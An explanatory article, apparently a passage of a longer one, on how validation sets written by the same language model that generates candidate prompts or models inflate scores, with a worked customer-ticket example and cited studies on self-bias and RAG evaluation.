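# Validation sets made by the same generator as the candidates: why scores are inflated and how to detect it

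## What it means for candidates and their validation set to share a generator

A validation set is a collection of tasks with recorded answers that a team uses to choose among several versions of a system. The team runs every version on the tasks, keeps the one with the highest score, and usually treats that score as a forecast of how the system will perform in use. For most of the history of machine learning, people gathered these tasks from the world and labelled them by hand. Language models can now write both the tasks and the answers, and in some projects the same model also writes the versions being compared, which tends to make the scores too high.

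A company wants a language model to sort customer-support tickets into categories such as billing, delivery and account access. The result depends heavily on the prompt, the written instructions the model receives with each ticket. An engineer asks a language model to write 100 prompts. The engineer has no labelled tickets to hand, so asks the same model to write 1,000, each with its correct category, and runs every prompt on every ticket. The best prompt scores 85%, but it does much worse on real tickets when the company starts using it.

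The example is hypothetical, but commercial tools support a similar procedure. Anthropic's *Evaluate prompts in the developer console* (2024) announced a feature in which a user describes a task, such as "Triage inbound customer support requests", and the company's model, Claude, writes the prompt. Another button has Claude write customer messages to test the prompt on. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Accessing the Evaluate Feature*, each click produces one more test case, and users can instead type in cases or import them from a file. The user still judges the outputs in this tool. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a later tool that helps people write both instruction files for Claude and the tests for those files, and also supplies agents that compare two versions without knowing which is which.

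Research systems have automated the whole cycle. In *SIPDO* (2025), by Yu, Yu and colleagues, one component picks a label and writes an example to fit it, at a set level of difficulty. When the current prompt gets the example wrong, another component analyses the error, rewrites the prompt, and retests it on the current failures and every example generated so far. The loop ends when no errors remain or the budget runs out, so a finished prompt can score 100% on the generated examples by construction. SIPDO's theoretical guarantee assumes that every generated label is correct. Yu and colleagues report results on existing benchmarks rather than this internal score. On college computer science questions, for example, their method reached 93%, against 89–90% for competing methods.

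### Terms

| Term | Meaning | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The process that produces synthetic data or candidates: a language model with its prompts, a simulator, a script | The language model and the engineer's requests to it |
| Candidate | Anything a team scores and chooses among, such as a prompt, a program, a trained model or a molecule | One prompt |
| Candidate pool | All the candidates that one selection chooses from | The 100 prompts |
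| Validation set | The tasks on which the team scores the candidates | The 1,000 generated tickets |
| Answer key | The right answers, or the tests, on record for those tasks | The category that the model attached to each ticket |
| Grader | A model or program that marks open-ended outputs in place of a fixed answer key | None; a company that wanted drafted replies would need one |
| Validation score | The share of validation items a candidate gets right according to the answer key or grader ("validation fitness" in evolutionary search) | 85% for the best prompt |
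| Real competence | The share of real tasks, drawn as they occur in use, that the candidate gets right by the true answer | The share of customers' own tickets that the prompt sorts correctly |
| Inflation | Validation score minus real competence | The distance between 85% and that share |

A shared-generator validation set comes from the same process as the candidates or from a closely related one. Closely related processes count because two models from one company, or one model under two prompts, can have many tendencies in common.

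Usage of "grader" varies elsewhere. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, uses it for any logic that scores performance, including a simple string comparison.

For a ticket *x*, let *c(x)* be the category a candidate assigns, *k(x)* the category in the answer key and *t(x)* the true category. The validation score is the frequency of *c(x) = k(x)* over generated tickets. Real competence is the probability that *c(x) = t(x)* over real tickets. The two measures use different tickets and different standards of correctness. With 1,000 items, the engineer knows a given prompt's success rate on generated tickets to within about two percentage points either way. This makes the score look precise, but real competence stays unknown until somebody labels real tickets.

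### Why teams do this

Cost and speed are much of the reason candidates and their validation set share a generator. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for developers, recommends many questions with automated grading over fewer with careful hand grading, and calls human grading "slow and expensive". It also tells developers to mirror the real distribution of tasks and to grade outputs with a different model from the one that produced them. One of its code samples repeats the advice about using a different model in a comment, but then uses Claude Opus 5.5 both to produce the outputs and to grade them. A product that has not launched also has no real tickets to build a validation set from.

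The other pressure comes from benchmarks, the published test sets on which developers compare models. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are so close together near the top that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds two further motives: developers want custom tests for more and more applications, and models are starting to surpass the people who would write the questions.

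Systems that build tests with language models have multiplied as a result. *BenchEvolver* (2026) uses models to turn programming problems from LiveCodeBench into harder ones, with reference solutions and tests. Leading models solve more than 90% of the LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt, but they scored between 27.5% and 62.6% on a 91-problem benchmark that mixes the new problems with difficult old ones. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used agents running on GPT-6.1-Sol to build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each from plain-language requests. The items draw on existing annotated datasets, and human reviewers checked the reference answers.

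A model-written test inflates scores when a team uses it to choose among candidates from the same source, not merely because a model wrote it. In *BenchEvolver*, the models' success rates fell even on problems they had written themselves, because the system kept only problems that its target models often failed.

### How this differs from overfitting, leakage and distribution shift

Three better-known problems also push a test score above performance in use. Their usual remedies do little for the engineer with the tickets.

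Ordinary overfitting to a validation set happens when repeated selection favours a candidate that suits the particular items in the set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, worked out how to separate this from other causes. They rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures, and split the change in error between old and new sets into three terms:

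change in error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap measures how far developers had tuned their models to the old items. The distribution gap measures any systematic difference between the sources of the two sets. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet set. If tuning had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more accuracy, because developers had more time to tune them to the old items. They lost less, and the models' ranking hardly changed, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images in the new sets.

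More recent evidence also suggests that this kind of overfitting is usually mild. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run they picked the best of 30 training configurations twice, once by its score on a validation set and once by its score on the test set itself, which textbooks advise against. Selecting on the test set gave a real advantage, but a small one compared with other sources of noise, and the ranking of models barely changed when all of them were selected this way.

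Testing on fresh items from the same source corrects for overfitting, but it leaves the other causes of the high score in the ticket example. Suppose the engineer asks the model for another 1,000 tickets and reruns the winning prompt on them. The prompt loses whatever luck it had with the first batch. Even if all 100 prompts were equally good, so that luck alone decided the winner, its score would fall by only about three points on average, to somewhere near 82–85%. Everything else that favoured the prompt remains, because the new tickets come from the same model under the same instructions. In Recht and colleagues' terms, a fresh batch removes the adaptivity gap and leaves the distribution gap, which here includes any errors in the answer key. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that generalization in the usual sense concerns more data from the same source and is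 "decidedly *not* about doing well on data from other sources".

Leakage is a broader category of error. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines it, quoting earlier work, as any feature of an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, documented such errors across 17 research fields and 329 papers. With language models, the word usually means only contamination, where test items get into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions, without being given any of that text in its input. When every leaked item was scored as zero, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6.

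The tickets need not involve any such leakage. The model wrote them for this one test, nobody trained a model on them, and the prompts can come from a separate session that contains no tickets, so a search for copied text would find nothing. One could stretch the broad definition of leakage to cover habits the prompts and tickets share, but removing duplicates would still not help.

A more similar problem is what *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls benchmaxxing, in which developers train on material that resembles a benchmark but doesn't include its items. The usual check is to alter the tasks slightly. On 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The check fails if the engineer asks the original generator to vary the tickets, because the variants will have the same patterns and the score will stay high.

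Distribution shift, finally, is a change in conditions between testing and use. For example, the company launches a new product, and customers ask questions that no earlier customer asked. The validation set was accurate when the company made it, and a prompt that a support manager wrote by hand would perform worse after the launch, as would the generated ones. Generated and real tickets also have different distributions, but that difference exists from the first day and is connected to the candidates, because the same process shaped the candidates and the generated tickets.

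Experiments show this connection. Yuan and colleagues had seven language models write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, then take their own and one another's. They divided each model's score by the group average and compared this ratio with the same ratio on human-written benchmarks. On the models' own tests, the ratio was higher by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or roughly 10% and 6% of an average model's score. An unrelated shift might favor some models, but there would be no reason to expect it to favor models on the tests they wrote. The estimates are rough because some of the models had apparently seen the human-written questions in training. The candidates in this experiment were also whole models, while the engineer's are prompts.

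### What can be shared

A generator can influence a test at four points: the task inputs, the answer key, the grader and the selection signal. It can influence any of these without the others, so a team that has made one independent of the generator may still have a problem with the rest.

The task inputs are the tickets without their categories. When a user of Anthropic's console has Claude write both the prompt and the test messages and then grades the replies personally, only these inputs share a generator with the candidates. Sharing a generator for the inputs affects which situations the candidates are tested on and how those situations are worded.

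The answer key can come from a different source than the tickets, since a person could label generated tickets and a model could label real ones. If a model treats complaints about a missing refund as delivery problems, it may record that category as the right answer, and a prompt written by the same model may lead to the same mistake and be scored as correct. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for tests of search engines, where a model may write the queries, the relevance labels or both. It reports bias in the resulting evaluations.

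When outputs are open-ended, a grader replaces the answer key. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) compares a model that rates its own text to a student who grades their own exam. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested machine translation with one model writing the source texts, grading the translations, or doing both. Each of the three models tested ranked itself first when it did both, averaged over four translation directions into English.

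The obvious response to a shared generator is to use different models for different jobs, as the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) does. GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and reference answers, seven models from four providers answered the questions, and three models from three providers judged the answers. The paper defends this design on the grounds that the generator, tested models and judges share no training pipeline, but one of the tested models, GPT-5, comes from the same company as GPT-5 Mini. The paper also argues that mistakes in the reference answers affect all models equally and so leave the rankings intact. This argument would fail if any tested model tended to make the same mistakes as the generator.

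The selection signal is the number a team uses to pick its winner. In the ticket example it is the validation score, which the company then reuses as evidence of how good the winner is. *DarwinX* (2026) separates selection from final measurement. Its system evolves the software around a web-browsing agent on synthetic tasks judged by a language model. It then freezes the result and measures it on an official suite of 1,260 tasks across ten applications, where fixed programs check the outcome. Because both the tasks and the scorer change, a version that had improved only at satisfying the judge would gain nothing on the final test.

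## Why the validation score and real competence come apart

The best prompt's 85% validation score is too high for two reasons. Some of the generated tickets carry the wrong category, and the prompt gets credit for repeating the error. The generated tickets also differ from the ones customers write. We can divide the inflation exactly between these two causes with a few lines of algebra.

### An exact split of the inflation

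Let *P* be the distribution of real tasks and *Q* the distribution of generated ones. As before, *c* is the candidate's answer to a task, *k* the answer in the key and *t* the true answer. With Pr_Q for a probability over generated tasks and Pr_P for one over real tasks,

inflation = Pr_Q(c = k) − Pr_P(c = t)

The candidate's true accuracy on generated tasks, Pr_Q(c = t), uses the same tasks as the validation score and the same standard of correctness as real competence. Subtracting it and adding it back gives

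inflation = [Pr_Q(c = k) − Pr_Q(c = t)] + [Pr_Q(c = t) − Pr_P(c = t)]

Wherever the key is right, *k* and *t* are the same answer, so the candidate matches both or neither. Those tasks cancel out of the left-hand bracket, and only tasks with wrong keys remain:

inflation = [Pr_Q(c = k, k wrong) − Pr_Q(c = t, k wrong)] + [Pr_Q(c = t) − Pr_P(c = t)]

The left-hand bracket is the answer-key term, the credit a candidate gets for repeating the key's wrong answers minus the credit it loses by being right where the key is wrong. The right-hand bracket is the input term, the drop in the candidate's true accuracy from generated tasks to real ones.

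The identity holds for any generator, as long as every task has one true answer. If a grader replaces the answer key, the answer-key term becomes the share of outputs that are bad but pass, minus the share that are good but fail.

### The ticket example in numbers

Suppose somebody carefully relabels the 1,000 generated tickets and finds that the key has the wrong category for 100 of them. The winning prompt is truly right on 800 of the 1,000. On the 100 tickets with wrong keys, it gives the same wrong category as the key 70 times, the right category 20 times and some other wrong category 10 times. That leaves 780 right answers on the 900 tickets with correct keys, so its score is 780 + 70 = 850, or 85%. The key term is 7 − 2 = 5 points, which is the 70 wrong answers marked right minus the 20 right answers marked wrong, as a percentage of the 1,000 tickets.

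The company then labels a large sample of real tickets. About 70% resemble the generated ones, and the prompt gets 80% of those right. The other 30% are kinds the model never wrote, and the prompt gets only 40% of those right. The prompt's real competence is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68%. The input term is 80 − 68 = 12 points, and total inflation is 17 points.

The support staff also have a classifier, a set of rules they wrote by hand. It is actually right on 800 of the generated tickets as well, but it makes its mistakes on different tickets. On the tickets with wrong keys, it is right 75 times and matches the key only 5 times, so it scores 725 + 5 = 730, or 73%. It gets 60% of the missing kinds right, so its real competence is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%.

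| | Generated prompt | Staff's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy on generated tickets | 80% | 80% |
| Credit for repeating wrong keys | 7 points | 0.5 points |
| Credit lost by being right where the key is wrong | 2 points | 7.5 points |
| **Validation score** | **85%** | **73%** |
| Accuracy on kinds never generated | 40% | 60% |
| **Real competence** | **68%** | **74%** |
| Key term | +5 points | −7 points |
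| Input term | +12 points | +6 points |
| Inflation | +17 points | −1 point |

On the validation set the prompt wins by 12 points. On real tickets it loses by 6.

The classifier is the better candidate, but it scores higher than the prompt only if the company repairs both faults. If the company corrects the 100 keys and changes nothing else, both candidates score 80%. If it instead adds the missing kinds in their real proportion, with correct labels, but keeps the old errors in the rest of the key, the prompt still leads, 71.5% to 69.1%.

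### Wrong keys can raise or lower a score

The classifier's key term is negative because the key marks many of its correct answers as mistakes. Errors in an answer key usually have this effect on a reasonably accurate candidate whose mistakes are unrelated to the key's, because it would be right on most of the tickets with wrong keys and would seldom choose the same wrong category. The prompt's 5 points therefore understate how much the shared errors help it. It gains 12 points relative to the classifier, which is equally accurate on the generated tickets.

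Statisticians have studied the same problem in fields where the reference standard is imperfect. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that accuracy commonly looks too low when the errors of a classifier and its reference are independent, and too high when they are strongly correlated. It also notes that independence often can't be assumed when both rest on the same process, as a prompt and an answer key do when they come from one language model.

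*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses a constructed example to show how large the effect can be. A reference test detects only half of infected patients but never gives a false positive. A new test detects 80% of infected patients. If the two tests' misses are unrelated, comparing the new test with the reference gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the comparison gives 96%. The reference also misses many of the infected patients the new test misses, so the comparison counts them as healthy and doesn't record them as failures of the new test.

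Yuan and colleagues prove a related result for language models. On average, models in a group agree with their own labels at least as often as with labels from a randomly chosen member of the group. For example, one model might file an ambiguous ticket under delivery 90% of the time and under billing 10% of the time, while another does the reverse. Each agrees with its own label 82% of the time and with the other's 18% of the time. If the label is equally likely to come from either model, the average is 50%. This calculation doesn't use the true category, so a model can score higher on its own labels even when its answers are no better than any other model's. The result may not hold for every individual model, and the proof assumes that a model labels a question the same way it answers one. A generated prompt shares this advantage only to the extent that it passes on the habits of the model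 that wrote it.

The key term cannot exceed the share of wrong keys, which is 10 points in the ticket example. If each task has only two possible answers, the term is positive whenever the candidate is wrong on more than half of the tasks with wrong keys, because every mistake on those tasks matches the key. In Yuan and colleagues' measurements, wrong labels contributed more to self-bias, the advantage a model has on its own test, than either subject matter or writing style did.

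### Inflation that spoils the level and inflation that spoils the ranking

A company may use a validation score to decide whether a candidate is good enough to use or to choose the best candidate. Inflation that is the same for every candidate makes the score unreliable for the first decision but doesn't affect the second. If the company will automate its sorting only above 80% accuracy, the prompt passes at 85% and then sorts 68% of tickets correctly. But a second prompt that sorted 70% correctly, with the same 17 points of inflation, would score 87%, and the company would be right to prefer it.

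For any two candidates,

difference in score = difference in real competence + difference in inflation

The prompt scores 12 points higher than the classifier on the validation set, although it is really 6 points worse, because its score is inflated by 18 points more (12 = −6 + 18). The ranking is wrong whenever the weaker candidate's extra inflation exceeds its real deficit. Of the 18 points here, 12 come from the key terms and 6 from the input terms. The absence of the difficult kinds of ticket raises each candidate's score by at least 6 points, but this shared inflation doesn't affect their order.

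When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, accuracy fell but the models' ranking hardly changed, so the shift was largely shared across models. A generator that writes only easy tickets could similarly raise nearly every candidate's score while leaving their ranking mostly unchanged.

The ranking is most likely to be wrong when some candidates come from the generator and others do not, as with the prompt and the staff's rules. When one model writes all 100 prompts in a pool, they may share much of the inflation, so the validation set may rank them fairly well while overstating how good they all are. The prompts can still differ in how closely they follow the generator's habits, and picking the highest score favours those that follow them most closely.

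### Why more generated items do not help

An engineer who distrusts the 85% might generate more tickets. The usual calculation seems to support this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For right-or-wrong items, the 95% margin on a score *s* from *n* independent items is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With 1,000 tickets, the confidence interval around the 85% score runs from 82.8% to 87.2%. With 100,000 tickets, it narrows to 84.8–85.2%. Real competence is 68% in both cases, so the score is still inflated by 17 points.

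Miller's formula treats a test's questions as a random sample from an unseen population of questions. For the engineer, that population is everything the model would write under the same instructions, with whatever answer keys it would attach. More tickets give a better estimate of the prompt's score on that population, which is the wrong quantity to estimate.

Correcting the margin for related items doesn't bring the true value inside the interval either. A model that writes ten tickets in one reply may make them similar, and ten similar tickets carry less information than ten independent ones. Miller's clustered standard errors allow for this. On DROP, a test that asks several questions about each passage of text, they were 3.05 times as large as the uncorrected ones. A correction of that size would widen the engineer's margin to about 6.7 points, but the lower end of the interval would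 still be 78%, ten points above the truth.

Significance tests have the same limitation when they compare candidates. *evalci (2026)*, which presents a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant. The tests are useful for identifying gaps that could be due to luck, but the prompt's lead over the staff's classifier would easily be significant. Even without the precision gained by comparing the two ticket by ticket, the 95% interval for the lead is 12 points plus or minus 3.5. With 100,000 tickets, the margin would shrink to about 0.35, and the engineer would become more certain of the wrong ranking.

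Survey research has a well-documented case of this. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, whose organisers took more care to make it representative, was about 4 points off, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

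People without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points in the Facebook survey, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. This resembles the input term, where the missing cases would also have lowered the result. Underrepresentation by education explains only part of the error, since the Census Bureau's survey adjusted for education and its estimate was still far too high.

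The large surveys did not reliably rank the states correctly either. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, where 1 means identical order. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, even though the survey overestimated the states' levels by at least as much as before. A biased sample can therefore give a usable ranking at one time and a poor one at another, and the size of the overall error does not show which.

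Bradley and colleagues also calculated the size of the simple random sample that would have been as accurate as each survey. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, it was fewer than 10 people. The same calculation for the engineer's 1,000 generated tickets gives between seven and eight correctly labeled real tickets. The result is still between seven and eight for 100,000 generated tickets, because nearly all of the error is inflation and almost none is sampling noise.

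Yuan and colleagues also found that enlarging a generated benchmark did not reduce self-bias when they merged tests from several models in equal parts. The models' average self-bias stayed at about 0.021 as the benchmark grew from 50 items per subtask to 100 and then 200. When they gave less weight to the more biased generators, self-bias fell slightly with size, from 0.014 to 0.011, because the extra items made it easier to estimate the weights.

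### What the input term contains, and how large it can get

The input term combines changes of several kinds. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to separate them. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate on data from West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method trains a second classifier to tell the two states' records apart and gives most weight to records that could plausibly come from either. Comparing performance on this shared group with performance in each state splits the loss into three parts:

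- cases common to both places, but with more of the hard ones in the new place
- a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answers
- cases that were rare or absent in the original data

If the generated tickets and their keys are the original data, and real tickets with true labels are the new data, these parts come to 0, 5 and 12 points for the prompt. The 5 points are the key term, which comes from tickets whose answer in the key differs from the true one. All 12 points of the input term come from kinds of ticket the model never wrote. If the model had written some tickets of every kind but too few of the hard ones, the engineer could give the hard ones more weight, but weighting can't make up for kinds that are missing entirely. Cai and colleagues note that the boundary between harder cases and rare ones is partly arbitrary, so a team shouldn't read much into it when both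 are present.

A simpler calculation works when tasks can be sorted into groups. *GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026) expresses the gap in error between a validation set and a test set as the change in each class's share times the error rate on that class, summed over all classes. With the two groups of tickets as classes, the prompt's extra error is (0.7 − 1) × 20 + (0.3 − 0) × 60 = 12 points. This assumes that tasks within a group are equally difficult in both sets, which is a strong assumption for generated text. If real tickets of the familiar kinds were messier than the generated ones, and the prompt got only 75% of them right, its real competence would fall to 64.5% and the input term would rise to 15.5 points.

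The input term also has an upper limit, which is the total variation distance between the generated and real inputs. This distance is the largest difference in any single event's probability between the two distributions. The limit holds because "the candidate gives the true answer" is one such event. In the ticket example, the probability that differs most is that of a ticket belonging to one of the missing kinds, which is 0 among generated tickets and 0.30 among real ones. The distance is therefore 0.30, and the input term can be at most 30 points. A candidate would reach that limit only by getting every generated ticket right and every ticket of a missing kind wrong.

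This bound comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how models trained on one source of data perform on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves that a classifier's error on the new source is at most the sum of its error on the old source, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and the difference between their correct labels. The distance is twice the total variation distance, so it is 0.60 in the ticket example. With the prompt's apparent error of 15% and a labelling difference of 10%, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 85%, while the actual error is 32%. Ben-David and colleagues expected the labelling difference to be small in practice, which is reasonable when people label both sources but less safe when the generator writes one of the answer keys.

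*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) removes the doubling and then tightens the bound further. If we ignore the wrong keys and start from the prompt's true error of 20% on generated tickets, the original theorem limits its real error to 80%, the version without the doubling to 50%, and the tightest version to 44%. The 44% is the worst case, in which the prompt fails on all of the missing 30% and a fifth of the other 70% (30 + 14 = 44), so its real competence is at least 56%.

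The distance is hard to measure for real data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists two limitations of the original bound: nobody can estimate total variation distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and the bound is very loose because it ignores the kind of classifier used. Ben-David and colleagues addressed these by counting only the differences that a given family of classifiers could detect, which can be estimated by training such a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The estimate then depends on the family. In one of the survey's examples, a linear classifier couldn't separate two mixed samples that a more flexible one separated fairly well. Most of the later bounds in the survey still include some term that can't be estimated.

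The figure of 0.30 also depends on describing tickets only by kind. If every generated ticket contained an order number in a format the company has never used, the distance between the full texts would be 1, and the bound would be 100 points even if every candidate ignored order numbers. The bound is more informative when a team applies it to kinds of task, but the team then has to know what share of its real tasks belongs to kinds the generator never writes.

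## Tasks the generator never writes

In the ticket example, 12 of the 17 points of inflation came from kinds of ticket the model never wrote. A generator usually has to supply an answer with each task, which favours tasks it can answer. Translation models, for instance, tend to avoid source text they translate badly. Generators also write full, specific sentences by default, and in many projects they work from one document at a time.

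### Questions drawn from a single document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the passages it finds. Test questions for these systems are usually generated from one document at a time. *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, uses this method. A language model receives a document or part of one, writes a realistic question that the text answers, and writes a reference answer from that text alone. Automatic checks then test whether the text answers the question. The prompts describe different users, from early-career students to experts, which varies the phrasing, but every question can still be answered from a single document.

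Real users often ask questions that no single document answers. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared two sets of questions for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and students supplied 322 that they had recently needed answered. No single page answered 157 (49%) of the students' questions, because they required live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to a page. The generated set contained no such questions, so it could not test whether the chatbot would decline to answer or refer a student to a person.

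The topics differed too. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions and 8% of the generated ones. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones.

Kucia and Gawlik then tested three search configurations on the generated questions and on the 165 student questions that had an answering page. The score is the share of questions whose answering page appeared in the top five results.

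| Search configuration | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, matching by meaning | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, matching by meaning | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, matching by meaning and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The scores fell by 29 to 37 points even though this comparison leaves out the half of the students' questions that no page answered. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, the same as the best configuration. The generated set also favoured the slowest configuration, whose keyword matching did not improve scores on the students' questions.

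The generated set's larger size does not explain the gap. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the slowest configuration never scored below 82.4%. However, the students' questions came from a survey, and people may write more briefly in a survey than to a chatbot.

### Wording that real users would not choose

Keyword matching helped with the generated questions because they were long and repeated words from the documents. They averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions, such as "Session end date?", averaged 6.8.

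A model may also use terms that a real user would learn only from the answer. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, using 100 search topics, each introduced by a short story about why somebody needs the information. In one story, a friend is worried after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", while a model's query mentioned prion disease and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob. Of the meaningful concepts in 77,004 generated queries, 7.4% were terms that appeared in relevant documents but in neither the story nor any human query. Two of the five prompts deliberately showed the models material from relevant documents, but such terms also appeared with each of the other three, one of which told the models to avoid them.

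These terms had little effect on overall evaluation results, explaining less than 2% of the variation. Human annotators confirmed only about 68% of the cases the automatic method flagged. Filtering the queries after generation removed 99% of the flagged terms, so this fault is easier to fix than missing topics.

Generated wording does not always make a task easier. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) examined search on the Danish National Encyclopedia, where users often type just a topic, such as "human anatomy". A method that combined keywords and meaning found at least one source for 72.2% of real queries. A method that takes more computation, in which a language model first drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches with that draft, found at least one for 86.4%.

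The two methods differed by 14.2 points on real queries and by 32.9 points on generated ones, even after a model had rewritten the generated queries as short keyword phrases. The generated phrases had a richer vocabulary than users' queries and matched the articles' wording less well. A team relying on the generated phrases would conclude that more than 90% of queries needed the expensive method, but only 27.8% of real queries did. These figures measure whether the search returned anything, not whether it returned the right article.

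In Warsaw, generated questions made keyword matching look more useful than it was, but in Denmark they made a method that partly relied on keyword matching look worse. The input term can be positive for one candidate and negative for another on the same test.

### A test that suits one choice and misleads on another

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied which choices a generated test can support. They used four datasets. SQuAD and ASQA are public question sets based on Wikipedia. Launchpad and Sales contain documentation from the software company Pega, questions people had asked its internal chatbots, and answers the company had edited.

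Each collection had between 94 and 100 human questions. GPT-4o wrote another 100 for each collection, usually five from each of 20 documents. The researchers used a simple prompt and deliberately did no automatic filtering, so the results apply to a basic version of the method.

The first experiment varied only the retrieval settings. GPT-4o-mini answered every question, using up to five passages, one passage, ten passages, or ten passages with no minimum standard of relevance. The second experiment kept retrieval fixed and compared five answering models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model. (The Llama model was missing from the Sales test.)

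In each experiment, van Elburg and colleagues ranked the versions once on the human questions and once on the generated ones. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of versions:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. Four versions make six pairs, so a single reversed pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

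The rankings of the retrieval settings agreed well on most measures. Average tau over the four collections was 0.84 for BLEU, which counts short runs of words that an answer shares with the reference answer, and 0.67 for two other measures of similarity to the reference.

The exception was context precision, which measures whether the relevant passages come near the top of the search results. Its average tau was only 0.08. On generated questions, context precision was high under every setting because the top passage was often all the system needed. On most of the human question sets, the version limited to one passage did clearly worse. This difference would make sense if each generated question comes from one document while real questions may need several.

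The two rankings of the answering models differed substantially, and tau was low or negative for several combinations of collection and measure. In both experiments, systems did worse on human questions than on generated ones.

The same generated questions were useful for the first choice because their bias affected the retrieval versions in similar ways. All the versions used the same answering model, so if clear, specific questions helped that model, they helped every version. Supplying more passages also tended to improve answers to both kinds of question.

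Answering models differ in style and may differ in how well they handle vague questions, which the generated sets seldom contained. GPT-4o also wrote the test it competed on, so its style may have given it an advantage. Van Elburg and colleagues offer these as possible explanations and did not test them separately. They did not calculate statistical significance, because each experiment compared so few versions.

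The Warsaw results show that retrieval choices are not always safe. Changing the number of passages probably affects short and long questions similarly, while adding keyword matching mainly helps questions with many keywords. Rahmani and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a search-engine competition. Systems tended to score higher on generated queries than on real ones, but the two rankings of systems were moderately to highly correlated. Their test had only 31 generated queries.

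### Valid questions that are too easy

A generated test can pass a common check, in which someone reads a sample of it, and still be easier than a test written by people. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, where they had GPT-4-Turbo recreate two reading tests originally written by crowdworkers. CondaQA tests whether a reader can work out what follows from a negated statement in a passage, and DROP requires operations such as counting or subtraction on facts in a passage.

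The researchers first checked whether the questions were valid, meaning that they met the original instructions. When prompts were based on the crowdworkers' instructions, only 25% of the CondaQA questions in a small sample were valid. The researchers then divided the task into steps, generated eight questions per passage and used further model calls to filter them. In samples of more than 100 of the resulting questions, one researcher judged 72.8% valid for CondaQA and 88.7% valid for DROP.

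Sixteen language-processing researchers also compared generated questions with the originals, without knowing which were which. They preferred the generated question slightly more often, 35.5% to 32.3% on CondaQA and 25.0% to 18.8% on DROP, and the rest were ties.

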